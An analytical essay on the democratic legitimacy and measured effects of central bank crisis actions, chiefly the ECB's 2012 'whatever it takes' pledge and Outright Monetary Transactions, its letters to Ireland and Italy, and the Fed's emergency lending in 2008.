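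Investors who lent to Spain also feared that it might leave the euro and repay them in a new currency worth less. Mario Draghi, who became the ECB's president in late 2011, called this convertibility risk. If investors see a 10 percent chance that this will happen within a year, and expect the new currency to lose 30 percent of its value, they will want about 3 percentage points of extra interest. The extra interest strains the state's budget and makes leaving the euro more attractive. If investors then raise their estimate to 15 percent, they will want 4.5 points.

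The ECB based its legal case on this second fear. When it changes its short-term interest rate, it relies on banks to pass the change on to households and firms, a process known as monetary transmission. By 2012 banks were lending less across borders inside the euro area. Draghi reported that the share of money market loans that crossed a border had fallen from 60 percent in mid-2011 to 40 percent. A rate cut in Frankfurt might therefore do little for a company in Spain. The ECB argued that if fear of a breakup was blocking transmission, removing that fear was part of its job of conducting monetary policy.

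It is hard to tell why an interest rate is high. Part of Spain's rate reflected fear of a breakup, but part reflected real doubts about Spain's budget and banks. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, argued that no one could in practice separate the two, and the German Constitutional Court later took up the argument. Draghi acknowledged that high rates did "not reflect only unfounded fears". When a reporter asked him in August 2012 how much of the extra interest came from convertibility risk, he gave no figure. Mody found the ECB's later evidence unpersuasive, and noted that threats by officials, including some at the ECB, had helped to start the talk of countries leaving.

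A lender of last resort faces the same problem when it has to decide whether a bank is sound. The ECB may well have been right about the panic, but its authority to act depended on its own diagnosis, which it did not quantify.

### From the June summit to the London speech

The ECB had bought the bonds of troubled states before its 2012 pledge. It began its Securities Markets Programme in May 2010 and expanded it in August 2011, and the programme's holdings came to about 3 percent of the euro area's GDP. The purchases did not end the crisis. Investors could see that the ECB was buying reluctantly and might stop, and Axel Weber, the head of the Bundesbank, resigned in protest at the purchases.

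At a summit in Brussels on June 28 and 29, 2012, euro area leaders promised to break the "vicious circle between banks and sovereigns" (Council of the European Union, *Euro Area Summit Statement*, 2012), in which a government weakens itself by rescuing its banks, and the banks weaken because they hold its bonds. They planned a single bank supervisor involving the ECB. Once it was running, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), a rescue fund set up by euro governments, could put capital directly into banks. They also agreed to use the rescue funds flexibly to calm markets.

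This was a real political commitment, but it could not stop a panic. Finland's prime minister told the other leaders that his country would not approve secondary market purchases by the rescue funds. The Finnish Government's *Finland's stance on secondary market operations communicated already at Euro area summit* (2012) gave two reasons: such purchases had proved ineffective, and the funds' resources were limited. The second reason was strong, because investors could work out when a limited fund would run out of money, and only the ECB could promise to keep buying.

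At an investment conference in London on July 26, Draghi said that "within our mandate" the ECB was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro", and added, "believe me, it will be enough." The published text, *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference* (2012), also includes a brief legal argument. Draghi said the mandate covered dealing with the extra interest that states paid where it did not reflect their own finances and hampered monetary transmission. He did not mention buying bonds.

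The next day, German Chancellor Angela Merkel and French President François Hollande said their countries were "determined to do everything to protect" the euro area. Bloomberg, which reconstructed the episode from dozens of interviews, considers this the endorsement that mattered most to markets. Peter Praet, the ECB's chief economist at the time, later said in the IMF's *Peter Praet revisits the ECB’s unconventional monetary policy response* (2019) that only Draghi could have stopped the panic, but that the June summit was the background to his success. Draghi has always denied making a deal with the leaders.

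### Who knew, and who objected

Accounts conflict over who knew about the pledge beforehand. A week after the speech, Draghi said his colleagues on the Governing Council, the ECB's main decision-making body, had already discussed every word of it (Draghi and Constâncio, *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)*, 2012). But Reuters' *Inside Mario Draghi's euro rescue plan* (2012), which relied largely on anonymous officials, reported that the speech shocked his aides and the council. "Nobody knew this was going to happen," a senior ECB official said. Timothy Geithner, who was US Treasury secretary in 2012, later claimed that Draghi had improvised the line and cleared it with no one, according to HuffPost.

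Geithner's version is probably too simple. Reuters found that secret papers on new ways of buying bonds had been circulating at the ECB since June. Bloomberg reports that Klaas Knot, the head of the Dutch central bank, asked Draghi in early July whether he had something in mind, and that Draghi answered, "Nothing concrete yet. But it needs to be big." In 2019 Draghi told the Financial Times that he had "reflected, consulted and deeply thought" about the message, but he didn't name anyone he had consulted.

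Draghi's version has a problem too. At the August press conference, a reporter reminded him that he had said after the July meeting that the council had not even discussed unconventional measures. Draghi did not dispute this and replied that the crisis had worsened. Most likely, the council had talked about the danger and the staff had worked on remedies, but nobody had approved a public promise to do whatever it took. Even on August 2, Draghi said that the council had given its committees "guidance" and had not made a decision. For six weeks, the pledge rested on Draghi's word, without a policy adopted by the council.

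Elected leaders learned of the pledge after Draghi made it. Jörg Asmussen, the German member of the ECB's board, alerted Merkel within hours, and his French colleague Benoît Coeuré sent word to Paris. A reporter later asked Draghi whether he had shown his plans to heads of state. Draghi said he had not, because the ECB was independent, and that the leaders "might not even want to know".

He was probably right about that. Merkel faced an election in 2013 and a public that was tired of bailouts. Mody argues that OMT let her support the euro while keeping her distance from the rescue. In mid-August she called Draghi's policies "completely in line" with those of Europe's leaders. The Bundestag, the German parliament, never reviewed or authorized OMT. Merkel's approval is some evidence of consent, since she could have opposed the plan and probably stopped it. But approval from a leader who preferred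 to avoid a vote, and had the most to gain from avoiding one, is much weaker than authorization by parliament.

The main opponent was Jens Weidmann, Weber's successor at the Bundesbank and a former adviser to Merkel. Draghi telephoned him soon after the speech, and when they met on July 30, Weidmann made clear that he would oppose any return to bond buying. On August 2 he asked Draghi to tell reporters that support had not been unanimous. Draghi did so but also named him, which broke with ECB practice and angered several council members. When the council approved OMT on September 6, Draghi announced one dissenting vote and invited reporters to guess whose it was.

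Weidmann was less isolated than the vote suggested. Reuters counted about half a dozen council members who sympathized with him, and their worries shaped the terms of the program. The Bundesbank objected mainly that buying bonds would relieve the pressure on governments to control their budgets, and that taxpayers in Germany and elsewhere would share the loss if a government failed to repay. Weidmann told the German Constitutional Court in June 2013 that OMT would spread these risks without parliamentary or democratic approval, according to a live report by the think tank Open Europe (2013).

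Like Draghi, Weidmann was unelected, so his dissent doesn't show what voters would have wanted. But he had identified a real oddity in how the ECB makes decisions. Each council member has one vote, regardless of the country's size, while the national central banks would have shared OMT's risks in proportion to their stakes in the ECB's capital. Germany had the largest stake, but Weidmann, the only German on the council to vote against the plan, could not stop it.

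### The terms of Outright Monetary Transactions

The ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012), the press release of September 6, set out how the program would work:

- The ECB would buy bonds in the secondary market, concentrating on those with one to three years left to run.
- It set no limit in advance on how much it would buy.
- A state first had to agree to a program with the euro area's rescue funds and accept its conditions. This could be a full rescue or a precautionary credit line. The ECB also wanted the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to help design the conditions.
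- The Governing Council kept full discretion over whether to start buying. It would stop once the purchases had achieved their aim, or if the state broke the conditions.
- In a default, the ECB would rank equally with private creditors.
- The ECB would withdraw from the banking system as much money as its purchases added, a practice called sterilization.
- It would publish its total holdings every week and a breakdown by country every month.

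Several of these terms were meant to keep the program within monetary policy. The ECB would sterilize its purchases to answer the charge that it would be printing money. Buying only short maturities kept the purchases close to the short-term rates that central banks normally influence. But it also gave governments a reason to borrow for shorter periods, which would have forced them to return to investors more often. Draghi acknowledged this danger but thought governments would not want to unbalance their debts.

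The ECB's promise to rank equally with other creditors got less public attention, but investors cared about it a great deal. Suppose a state owes €100 billion, €40 billion of it to the ECB, and defaults, repaying only €70 billion. If the ECB is paid first, it gets its full €40 billion, and private investors receive €30 billion of the €60 billion they are owed, or 50 cents per euro. If everyone ranks equally, private investors get 70 cents per euro and the ECB loses €12 billion. Had the ECB kept the right to be paid first, each purchase would have made the remaining bonds riskier, which might have driven private investors away. Equal treatment solved that problem by exposing the public to losses, which was what the Bundesbank feared.

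At the press conference that day, a reporter noted that the treaty did not give the ECB the job of deciding which currency countries used, and asked what "democratic legitimation" Draghi had for calling the euro irreversible. Draghi replied that preserving the euro fell "squarely within our mandate" (Draghi and Constâncio, *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)*, September 6, 2012). He explained more fully in his *Interview in the Financial Times* (2019) that the ECB has to keep prices stable in euros, which it cannot do if there is no euro.

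The argument has some force, because no sensible reading of the mandate would require the ECB to let its currency disappear. But it doesn't justify everything Draghi needed it to, because the euro could survive the departure of one member, and keeping every member in is a different goal from keeping prices stable. The argument also sets no obvious limit on what the ECB may do, since almost any measure might help to preserve the currency. When another reporter asked how he would win back the trust of the German public, Draghi said that "the proof is in the pudding" and pointed to the ECB's record on inflation. He was claiming output legitimacy before anyone could know whether OMT would work.

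### Why a promise was enough

Bagehot advised central banks to lend without limit during a bank run, and OMT applied that advice to the market for government bonds. A fund manager may believe that Spain will repay its debt unless other investors panic. If the ECB will buy from everyone, that manager gains nothing by selling first. Most managers therefore keep their bonds, interest rates fall, and the ECB may not have to buy any bonds.

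The promise also discouraged speculators. Someone who bets that bond prices will fall needs other people to sell, and cannot outlast a buyer that creates its own money. Draghi said in August that it was "pointless to bet against the euro". He described the situation as a "bad equilibrium", meaning that investors' fears were producing the conditions that justified them. If he was right, changing investors' expectations would be enough to end it.

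Investors still had reasons for doubt. No state had asked for help, and OMT could not begin until one did. The September press release referred to a legal act that the ECB had yet to adopt. German opposition might have made the ECB hesitate, as it had with its earlier purchases. Bloomberg reports that the ECB later conceded in the German Constitutional Court that the program had some limits after all. Merkel's support therefore mattered as much as the technical design. If Germany's government had openly rejected the promise, investors would have had reason to test it. They never tested it, and in 2019 Draghi's interviewers compared OMT to a nuclear deterrent.

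Because OMT worked as a deterrent and the ECB never bought bonds under it, parliaments and auditors had very little to examine. The ECB had promised to publish its holdings each week, but it had none, so there were no purchase prices to check and no profits or losses to report. Elected governments would have had to approve a rescue program for a state before the ECB could buy its bonds, but no state applied. Outsiders could examine only the wording of the ECB's offer, whereas in the Fed's case they could eventually examine what secured each loan and work out who would have borne the losses.

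An offer can be costly before any money moves. If there was a 5 percent chance that the ECB would end up with the €40 billion of bonds in the earlier example and lose €12 billion on them, the promise had an expected cost of €600 million on the day Draghi made it. Insurers charge for taking on that kind of risk, even in years when nobody makes a claim. The ECB's supporters can answer, perhaps correctly, that the promise made a breakup less likely and that a breakup would have cost taxpayers far more. But parliaments normally decide whether to accept a small chance of a large public loss to reduce a greater danger, as they do when they approve guarantees.

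### Leverage over elected governments

The objection to spreading losses comes mainly from countries that might have to pay for a rescue. People in the countries that needed one complained instead that an unelected central bank had gained influence over their governments' budgets, because it could attach conditions to its help.

In September, a reporter asked Draghi about OMT's conditions. If the ECB was buying bonds to repair monetary transmission, why would it stop when a government broke its budget promises, since the damage to transmission would be the same? Draghi answered that bad policies had put these countries in trouble, so the purchases would not work unless governments changed course, and that a central bank that bought bonds unconditionally would lose its independence. This makes sense as economics, and the conditions also protected the ECB from the charge of funding governments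 freely. But his answer implies that OMT could not succeed as monetary policy alone. The more the program depended on pension and budget reforms, the further it reached into matters that the treaties had left to national governments.

Two letters from before OMT show this leverage in practice. The first concerned Ireland, whose banks were collapsing in 2010 after a property boom. They were surviving partly on Emergency Liquidity Assistance, loans from the Irish central bank against poorer collateral than the ECB would normally accept. According to Wilsher, the ECB's Governing Council could block these loans by a two-thirds majority.

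On November 19, 2010, Jean-Claude Trichet, Draghi's predecessor, wrote to Brian Lenihan, the Irish finance minister. Trichet (2010) said the council had approved more assistance the day before, but would approve further loans "only if we receive in writing a commitment" on four points. Ireland had to ask the other euro governments for financial support. It had to commit to budget cuts, structural reforms and bank restructuring, all in agreement with the European Commission, the IMF and the ECB. It had to provide the capital its banks needed, using its own cash reserves as well as the rescue money. And it had to guarantee repayment of the emergency loans. Trichet wanted a response before markets opened the following week.

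The ECB's *Irish letters*, a page of documents and explanations, defends this partly by blaming the crisis on Irish policies, including weak bank supervision and a guarantee of the banks' debts that the government introduced without consulting its European partners. By November 2010, loans to Irish banks from the ECB and the Irish central bank had reached about €140 billion, or 85 percent of Ireland's GDP. This was around a quarter of all the ECB's lending, though Ireland held less than 1 percent of the ECB's capital. The rules required borrowers to be solvent and to provide adequate collateral, so the council had a duty to act. The ECB also argues that markets had already lost confidence in Ireland, which would have needed a rescue anyway.

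Much of this is persuasive. Any lender with that much at stake would ask for a guarantee and insist that the banks get more capital, and Irish voters had no right to unlimited credit from the rest of the euro area. The demand for structural reforms is harder to defend as a lender's precaution, because it gave the ECB a say in how Ireland would run its economy, under a threat that no elected government could realistically defy. Even if Ireland would have asked for a rescue without the letter, Irish voters could not judge that, because the ECB did not publish the letter until November 2014, after the European Ombudsman had asked it to reconsider.

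The letter to Italy was less explicit about consequences and far more detailed about policy. Trichet and Draghi, then governor of the Bank of Italy, wrote to Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi on August 5, 2011. The newspaper Corriere della Sera published the letter in September under the title *Un'azione pressante per ristabilire la fiducia degli investitori* (2011). Trichet and Draghi called on Italy to balance its budget in 2013, a year earlier than planned, mainly by cutting spending. They wanted large-scale privatization of local services, looser rules on hiring and dismissal, and firm-level wage bargaining. They also suggested a higher retirement age for women in the private sector and, if necessary, lower pay for public employees.

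They also specified how Italy should legislate. They considered it "crucial" that the government act as soon as possible by decree-laws, which parliament would ratify by the end of September, and they thought a constitutional amendment on budget rules would be appropriate. Parliament would therefore vote only after the government had acted, and by a deadline the ECB had set.

The letter did not offer to buy Italian bonds in return, as the news agency MNI (2011) pointed out when the text leaked. But Jacobin's *Dear Prime Minister* (2018), a critical account from the left, treats the letter's demands as conditions for a rescue, and Bloomberg also describes it as demanding reforms in exchange for support. The timing supports this reading. Two days after the letter, the ECB publicly welcomed new measures announced by Italy and Spain, and it then bought Italian bonds. On August 13 the Italian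 cabinet adopted a €65 billion package by decree, which the Corriere journalist Marro said the ECB had dictated.

The ECB had less control than that suggests. Reuters reports that Berlusconi dropped promised reforms within days of the purchases. Several council members felt he had deceived them, which is largely why they insisted in 2012 that a state sign up to a formal program before the ECB would buy its bonds.

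The formal program had better throughput legitimacy than a confidential letter with a deadline. The ECB required conditions but left their content to governments, the European Commission and the IMF, and the other euro governments would have had to approve the support. OMT's conditions also never bound anyone. In August 2012 Draghi confirmed that Italy could get help only if its new prime minister, Mario Monti, asked for a program and accepted the terms. Monti did not ask, and Italy benefited from the calmer markets anyway. The complaint about leverage is therefore much stronger against the ECB's actions in 2010 and 2011 than against OMT.

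The ECB had this leverage even without OMT, whether or not anyone there wanted it. In 2015, when Greece again came close to default, lending to its banks by the ECB and the Greek central bank peaked at €127 billion, or 71 percent of the country's GDP. Cutting off the loans would probably have forced Greece out of the euro. Draghi recalled that one finance minister hinted that the ECB should have stopped lending long before. Draghi replied that governments could push Greece out themselves if they wanted to, but should not "use the ECB to do it".

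## Whether the interventions worked, and who could tell

The losses that critics feared in 2008 and 2012 did not occur. Borrowers repaid the Fed with interest, and the ECB never bought a bond under OMT. But defenders of both central banks make a broader claim, that these actions ended the panics and left the public better off. Testing it means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the Fed had lent only to ordinary banks, or if Draghi had not pledged in London to preserve the euro. Nobody can observe either alternative, so every estimate of success relies on some substitute for it.

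### What the Fed got back

Fed credit under Section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion in November 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service. Borrowers repaid all of it, and the Fed earned more than $30 billion. None of its broad lending programs suffered a default. Of these, the commercial paper program had the weakest legal basis and earned the most, $6.1 billion. More than half of the Fed's total profit came from AIG, and the Treasury made another $17.6 billion by selling the AIG shares the government had taken in return for the Fed's loan.

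In these figures, profit is whatever the Fed received beyond what it paid out, without subtracting administrative costs or the interest it could have earned by holding Treasury bonds instead. Michael Fleming and Nicholas Klagge, whose New York Fed study the Congressional Research Service cites, subtracted the lost interest for the broad programs. They put interest and fees at $8.1 billion and the cost of funds at $1.1 billion, so the programs still made $7 billion.

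A loan can also be repaid on time because another public body has supported the borrower. The Treasury took over part of the AIG rescue from November 2008, and it was also buying bank shares with money Congress had approved in October. The Fed's repayment record is therefore partly due to the government's support for the whole financial system, not only to the Fed's choice of loans.

Judging the programs by how much firms used them is no easier. Most of them shrank quickly in 2009 as markets recovered, as Bagehot would have wanted. The Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility, which lent to investors who bought bundles of car loans, student loans and similar debts, peaked at $48 billion, although the Treasury had envisaged $1 trillion. It may have failed, or its existence may have reassured investors so well that few needed it. Supporters of OMT give the second explanation for why nobody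 used that program.

### Why repayment does not show that the risk was fair

Suppose the Fed lends $100 billion for a year at 3 percent when Treasury bonds pay 2 percent. There is a 95 percent chance that the borrower repays in full, and a 5 percent chance that the economy collapses and the Fed recovers only $60 billion. The average result is a gain of $0.85 billion (95 percent of $3 billion, minus 5 percent of $40 billion). Treasury bonds would earn $2 billion without that risk. The loan is a bad deal for the public, but it will probably show a profit of $3 billion.

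The example still makes the loan look better than it is, because the loss would come during a depression, when taxpayers could least afford it. A private lender would charge extra interest for that risk. Taxpayers bore it in 2008, since any losses would have reduced the income that the Fed pays the Treasury each year, as the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Turmoil* (2010) explains. Private investors had refused to take the first losses on the commercial paper program, so they evidently did not think the fees justified the risk.

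The later Congressional Research Service report judges that some of the Fed's loans exposed taxpayers to greater risk than its ordinary lending to banks, and that the broad programs proved less risky in hindsight than they had appeared. The second judgment is less certain than the first, because the absence of a disaster is weak evidence of whether its chance was 5 percent or 1 percent.

The Fed still had reason to charge less than a frightened private lender would have, because private prices stop being a good guide in a panic. If the Fed's lending cut the chance of a depression from 20 percent to 5 percent, the public gained far more than the interest, and none of that gain appears in the loan accounts. A rescue that lost $20 billion might still have been an excellent use of public money. Whether the loans made or lost money is therefore a poor test of whether they worked, and the Fed's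 defenders would make a stronger case by arguing that the lending prevented a depression.

### Whether policy calmed the 2008 panic or made it worse

It is hard to prove from the timing of events that the interventions worked. The American economy shrank in the autumn of 2008 at the fastest pace since quarterly records began in 1947, as Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis the Endgame* notes, and the Fed's emergency lending peaked in those months. Because emergency lending tends to be largest in the worst crises, someone looking only at the dates might conclude that it caused the slump. *Financial Crisis the Endgame* concludes instead that the official response was critical in stopping the crisis.

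In *Economic Policy and the Financial Crisis*, the Stanford economist John Taylor puts "specific government actions and interventions" first among the causes of the crisis and of its worsening. He argues that the Fed had kept interest rates far too low in the years before it. He also cites the timing of the stock market crash, which he charts in *Causes of the Financial Crisis and the Slow Recovery* (2014). Share prices fell 28 percent between September 19, when the Treasury announced its $700 billion plan, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), and October 13, when it announced a revised one. The worst of the fall therefore came after the plan appeared, rather than right after Lehman's bankruptcy on September 15. Taylor told Big Think that the confused presentation of TARP, with a proposal less than three pages long and officials who could not answer questions about it, was probably the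 "most damaging part of this whole episode".

Frederic Mishkin, a Fed governor until that August, gives a different account of the same weeks. In *Over The Cliff* (2010), he regards Lehman's failure as a key trigger but counts AIG's collapse, the run on the Reserve Fund and the struggle to get TARP through Congress as at least as important.

Taylor and Mishkin agree that the fight over TARP did harm, but they would draw different lessons from it. Share prices plunged on September 29, when the House rejected the plan. Investors who thought the plan itself was the danger should have been relieved. But a plan that appears without warning and then fails in a vote is also the kind of unpredictability that Taylor complains about. The dates are not enough to tell which account is right, because too much happened within four weeks. A large investment bank failed, the Fed rescued an insurer, savers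 fled money market funds and Congress voted twice.

Taylor's argument applies less to the Fed's lending programs than to the Treasury's plan and earlier interest rates. Even if he is right, the lending may have helped once the panic had started. But officials deserve less credit for ending a crisis if they helped cause it, and an account of their success that begins with the rescue leaves out any such role.

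### Looking for a comparison group

One way around the missing comparison is to find firms or banks that did not get help. The commercial paper program, for example, bought only highly rated paper, so a researcher could compare borrowing costs for companies just above and just below the cutoff, before and after the program began. If costs fell only for the eligible companies, the program probably caused the difference. But if the program calmed the whole market, costs would fall for both groups, and the comparison would miss most of the benefit. This method measures relative gains well, but it provides only weak evidence about whether the Fed prevented a depression.

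*Whatever It Takes* (Acharya, Eisert and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies that compared banks that took TARP capital with banks that did not, and reports conflicting results. Two studies found that the rescued banks lent more, one that they lent less, and two that their lending did not change. A sixth found that lending fell at large rescued banks and did not change significantly at small ones. Part of the difficulty is that banks that sought or accepted government capital already differed from the others. These studies concern the Treasury's capital, not the Fed's loans, but they show that findings can conflict even when researchers have a comparison group.

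The same research offers some evidence on whether rescues create moral hazard. Two of the TARP studies found that rescued banks went on to make riskier loans. A third found no change, and a fourth found more risk at large banks and less at small ones. A study of German banks between 1999 and 2009 found that bailouts reduced risk-taking. Rescuers sometimes replace managers or impose conditions, which may explain why a bailout can make a bank more careful.

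Studies of rescued banks also do not measure the moral hazard that worries critics most, which is that a rescue may change the behavior of firms that have never needed help and of their lenders. Someone who lent to Lehman in the summer of 2008 had just watched the Fed protect Bear Stearns' creditors, and had less reason to check Lehman's accounts closely. The Fed supervises banks partly to counter this effect, but it did not supervise Bear Stearns or AIG. The resulting losses may appear years later at another firm, and no one would count them as a cost of the original loan.

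### What Draghi's words did to bond prices

For OMT, economists have a better substitute for the missing comparison, because the ECB acted through announcements on known dates. An event study measures how far prices move in a short window around an announcement. If nothing else important happened in that window, the announcement probably caused the movement.

Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, applied this method to three dates: Draghi's London speech on July 26, 2012, his press conference on August 2 and the publication of the terms on September 6. They compared the change in government bond yields (the interest rates implied by bond prices) on each date and the day after with changes on ordinary days between January 2007 and February 2013. They then removed the effect of other economic news, using the gap between forecasts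 and published figures for 151 kinds of data release.

| Change in yield (percentage points) | Italy, 2-year | Spain, 2-year | Italy, 10-year | Spain, 10-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 26–27 | -1.07 | -1.20 | -0.52 | -0.66 |
| August 2–3 | -0.69 | -0.87 | +0.13 | +0.28 |
| September 6–7 | -0.24 | -0.27 | -0.44 | -0.77 |
| Total, all three | -1.99 | -2.34 | -0.82 | -1.15 |
| Total after removing other news | -1.75 | -2.09 | -0.69 | -0.97 |

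Over half of the fall in Italian and Spanish two-year yields came in the two days after Draghi began to speak in London, six weeks before the ECB had a program. The detailed terms lowered yields by only about another quarter of a percentage point, though investors may have guessed much of their content by then. French and German two-year yields hardly moved, which suggests that the announcements did not simply push down interest rates everywhere.

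The size of the measured effect depends on how many days of market movement are counted. Before removing the effect of other news, the total fall in Spain's two-year bond yields was 0.94 percentage points over one-day windows, 2.34 over two days and 3.25 over three. Even the smallest of these is a large response to a few sentences from a central banker. The researchers chose two days because bond prices may react slowly when few people are trading. That is reasonable, but a longer window also includes more unrelated events.

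Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen (2017), in *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases*, used the same three dates and also found that Italian and Spanish two-year yields fell by about 2 percentage points. They warn that an event study measures only the effect of news that surprised investors on the day. If investors already partly expected the ECB to act, the full effect was larger than the measured one. The method also measures investors' first beliefs about a policy, which may differ from its later effects.

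Their results for the ECB's earlier bond purchases show why this warning matters. The Securities Markets Programme lowered two-year yields in Italy and Spain by about 2 points as well, according to *Quantifying the Impact of ECB Policies during the Debt Crisis* (2018), an NBER summary of the paper. Anyone who ran the test in August 2011 would have judged that program a success, yet Spain's ten-year borrowing rate reached a record less than a year later. The calm lasted after OMT, but an event study cannot explain why. Governments were also cutting deficits and setting up a common bank supervisor in those years, and Altavilla and colleagues credit OMT with only part of the later improvement.

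### Which fear the ECB removed

The ECB's legal case rested on convertibility risk, the fear that a country would leave the euro. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried to measure how much of the fall in yields came from removing that fear. They began with bonds that the Italian, Spanish and Portuguese governments had issued in dollars under foreign law. A government that left the euro could not convert those bonds into a new currency by passing a law at home, so their yields should reflect only the risk of default. Companies' local bonds would be converted, so the researchers estimated the fear of a euro exit by comparing the yield on a safe company's local bonds with the price of insurance against its default. They attributed the rest of the government's extra borrowing cost to market segmentation, which means that some investors could not or would not trade in a market, leaving bonds mispriced.

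For the Securities Markets Programme and OMT together, reduced fear of leaving the euro accounted for 15 percent of the fall in yields in Spain, 24 percent in Portugal and none in Italy. Lower default risk accounted for 30 to 42 percent in the three countries, and reduced market segmentation accounted for the rest.

These results are awkward for the ECB, because it built its legal case on the fear that countries would leave the euro, which had the smallest share in all three countries. The part of the fall that came from lower default risk looks more like support for governments than a repair to monetary policy. Segmentation, which had the largest share in Italy and Spain, helps the ECB's case somewhat, since the bank had also said that parts of the bond market were not working properly. Neither finding is firm enough to settle the argument. The Italian estimate depends on the bonds of one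 energy company, ENI. Fears of exit and default also reinforce each other, because a country that might leave the euro is more likely to default. The percentages also combine two programs, and only OMT carried Draghi's promise to preserve the currency.

### What calmer markets did for the economy

To estimate OMT's effect on growth, Altavilla and colleagues fed the fall in two-year bond yields into a statistical model of France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In the model, output after three years was 1.5 percent higher in Italy and 2 percent higher in Spain than it would have been without OMT. Lending was 3.6 percent higher in Italy and 2.3 percent higher in Spain.

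The result depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that yields would stay about 2 points lower for the full three years, whereas the event study covered only a few days. They also estimated, for both countries, about an 80 percent chance that OMT raised output at all. That is decent evidence of a benefit, but in their conclusion they call the effects on growth "statistically significant", a phrase economists usually reserve for much higher probabilities.

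Draghi himself said in November 2014 that the improvement in financial markets had "not transferred fully into the economic sphere". Acharya and colleagues offer a partial explanation. When Draghi's pledge raised the price of Italian and Spanish bonds, banks that owned them became richer without anyone voting to give them money. The capital of banks in the five most troubled countries rose by about 8 percent on average, and that of other banks in the sample by about 1 percent. But many of the banks that gained were still weak. They used their gains to lend to existing customers who were struggling to repay, because defaults would have forced the banks to admit losses.

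Economists call such borrowers zombie firms. To identify them, Acharya and colleagues looked for distressed companies that were paying less interest than the safest companies in Europe, a rate no lender would offer on commercial grounds. About 8 percent of the loans in their sample after the OMT announcement met this test. The loans mostly postponed trouble, since around 15 percent of the zombie firms had defaulted by 2016, twice the rate of the others. Healthy firms suffered too, because they had to compete with rivals that banks were keeping in business. Where the share of zombie firms had risen by a typical amount, employment at healthy firms grew 5.5 percentage points less than it would have without the rise. Some of this may reflect industries already in decline, where one would expect both more zombie firms and less hiring.

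This evidence weakens the claim that OMT restored the economy, but it doesn't show that the ECB should have stayed silent. Well-capitalized banks, unlike the weak ones, lent more to healthy firms. Acharya and colleagues think the program probably prevented a worse downturn or even a breakup of the euro, and that governments should also have recapitalized weak banks or forced them to close. The ECB could calm investors with an announcement, but only governments could supply the money and laws needed to repair the banks. The June 2012 summit's plan to put ESM money directly into banks still had to wait for the single supervisor.

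### Who gained

Krishnamurthy and colleagues estimate that share prices across the European Union rose about 13 percent in response to OMT. They use the rise in share and bond values to estimate the combined benefit of OMT and the Securities Markets Programme at around €1 trillion, and they put the cost to taxpayers in the stronger euro countries at no more than €275 billion. By these estimates, the benefit to Europe as a whole far exceeded the cost. But the risk also fell on people who owned no shares or bonds. A German taxpayer without investments, for example, gained at most indirectly, through a healthier economy.

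The calculation leaves out the wages of people who would have lost their jobs in a deeper slump, which could be the largest benefit to poorer households. So it would be wrong to conclude that OMT mainly helped the rich. Gains to investors appear in market prices within hours, but measuring gains to workers requires knowing what would have happened without the intervention, which nobody can observe.

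The Fed's lending raises a similar question. Only 18 firms borrowed from each of its two programs for securities dealers. The AIG loan helped the insurer's policyholders and also its trading partners, who could collect what it owed them. Defenders can fairly answer that a lender of last resort has to lend where the panic is, and that a collapse would have hurt people who had never heard of AIG. But this again depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the lending.

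Who gains also depends on what a central bank buys. After 2008 the Fed turned to quantitative easing, buying huge amounts of government bonds and mortgage securities to lower long-term interest rates. Acharya and colleagues summarize research that found banks responded by making more of the kinds of mortgages the Fed was buying. One study found that banks that benefited from the mortgage purchases also cut lending to businesses. A policy that helps homeowners refinance may therefore leave a small company with less credit, and legislatures normally make that kind of choice.

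### Central banks as judges of their own policies

Two of the three economists who estimated OMT's effect on growth, Altavilla and Lenza, worked at the ECB, which also published the paper with a note that the views were the authors' own. Central banks produce much of the research on whether their own policies work, and they employ many of the economists who know most about monetary policy.

*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) tested whether central bank staff and academics reach different results, using 54 studies of quantitative easing and similar policies in the United States, Britain and the euro area. Every central bank paper found a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic papers did. On average, the studies found that these policies raised output by 1.57 percent at the peak. Papers written entirely by central bankers tended to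 report an effect 0.72 percentage points larger than those written entirely by academics, after allowing for the country and the authors' experience.

Career incentives may explain part of the gap. Central bank economists who reported larger effects on output tended to have more successful careers afterwards. A substantially larger estimate was associated with a rise of about half a rank. Researchers at the Bundesbank, whose leaders disliked these policies, found smaller effects than academics did, although that evidence is weak. Of 24 central banks that answered a survey, 38 percent said managers always reviewed research papers before publication.

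A more innocent explanation is that people who believe in the power of monetary policy may be more likely to take jobs at central banks. Academics are biased too, because journals prefer striking results, but this would probably push their estimates up. Fabo and colleagues also found no sign that central bankers judged their own bank's program more favorably than another's, though few of the studies allowed that comparison.

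In *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, Weale and Wieladek (2023) disputed the main result. Both had worked at the Bank of England, and their own research was in the sample. They pointed out that a few central bank papers with very large estimates strongly influenced the average, because the standard method squares each study's distance from the trend and so gives extreme studies a lot of weight. For purchases worth 1 percent of GDP, the gap between central bankers' and academics' estimates of the effect on output was 0.16 percentage points with that method, 0.06 with a method based on the median, and 0.02 with one designed to resist several kinds of extreme value. Neither of the two smaller gaps was statistically distinguishable from zero. The findings on careers and on the more positive language of central bank papers held up.

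Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues replied in 2023, in a paper also called *Fifty Shades of QE*, that extreme estimates should not be played down, just as nobody studying earthquakes would play down the big ones. These estimates came from competent papers, many in good journals, and leading central bankers had cited them in speeches to defend their policies. When the team compared low, middling and high estimates separately, central bankers reported larger effects at every level, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

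The two sides are partly answering different questions. Weale and Wieladek have good grounds for doubting that the typical central bank study is biased. Fabo and colleagues are more persuasive about the studies that reach the public, since a legislator who hears that "research shows" a policy worked has probably heard about one of the large estimates. Fabo and colleagues also had ties to central banks, which complicates any simple division between insiders and critics. By the time of the reply, two of the four worked at Slovakia's central bank, a third sat on its board, and the ECB had published their original paper in its series.

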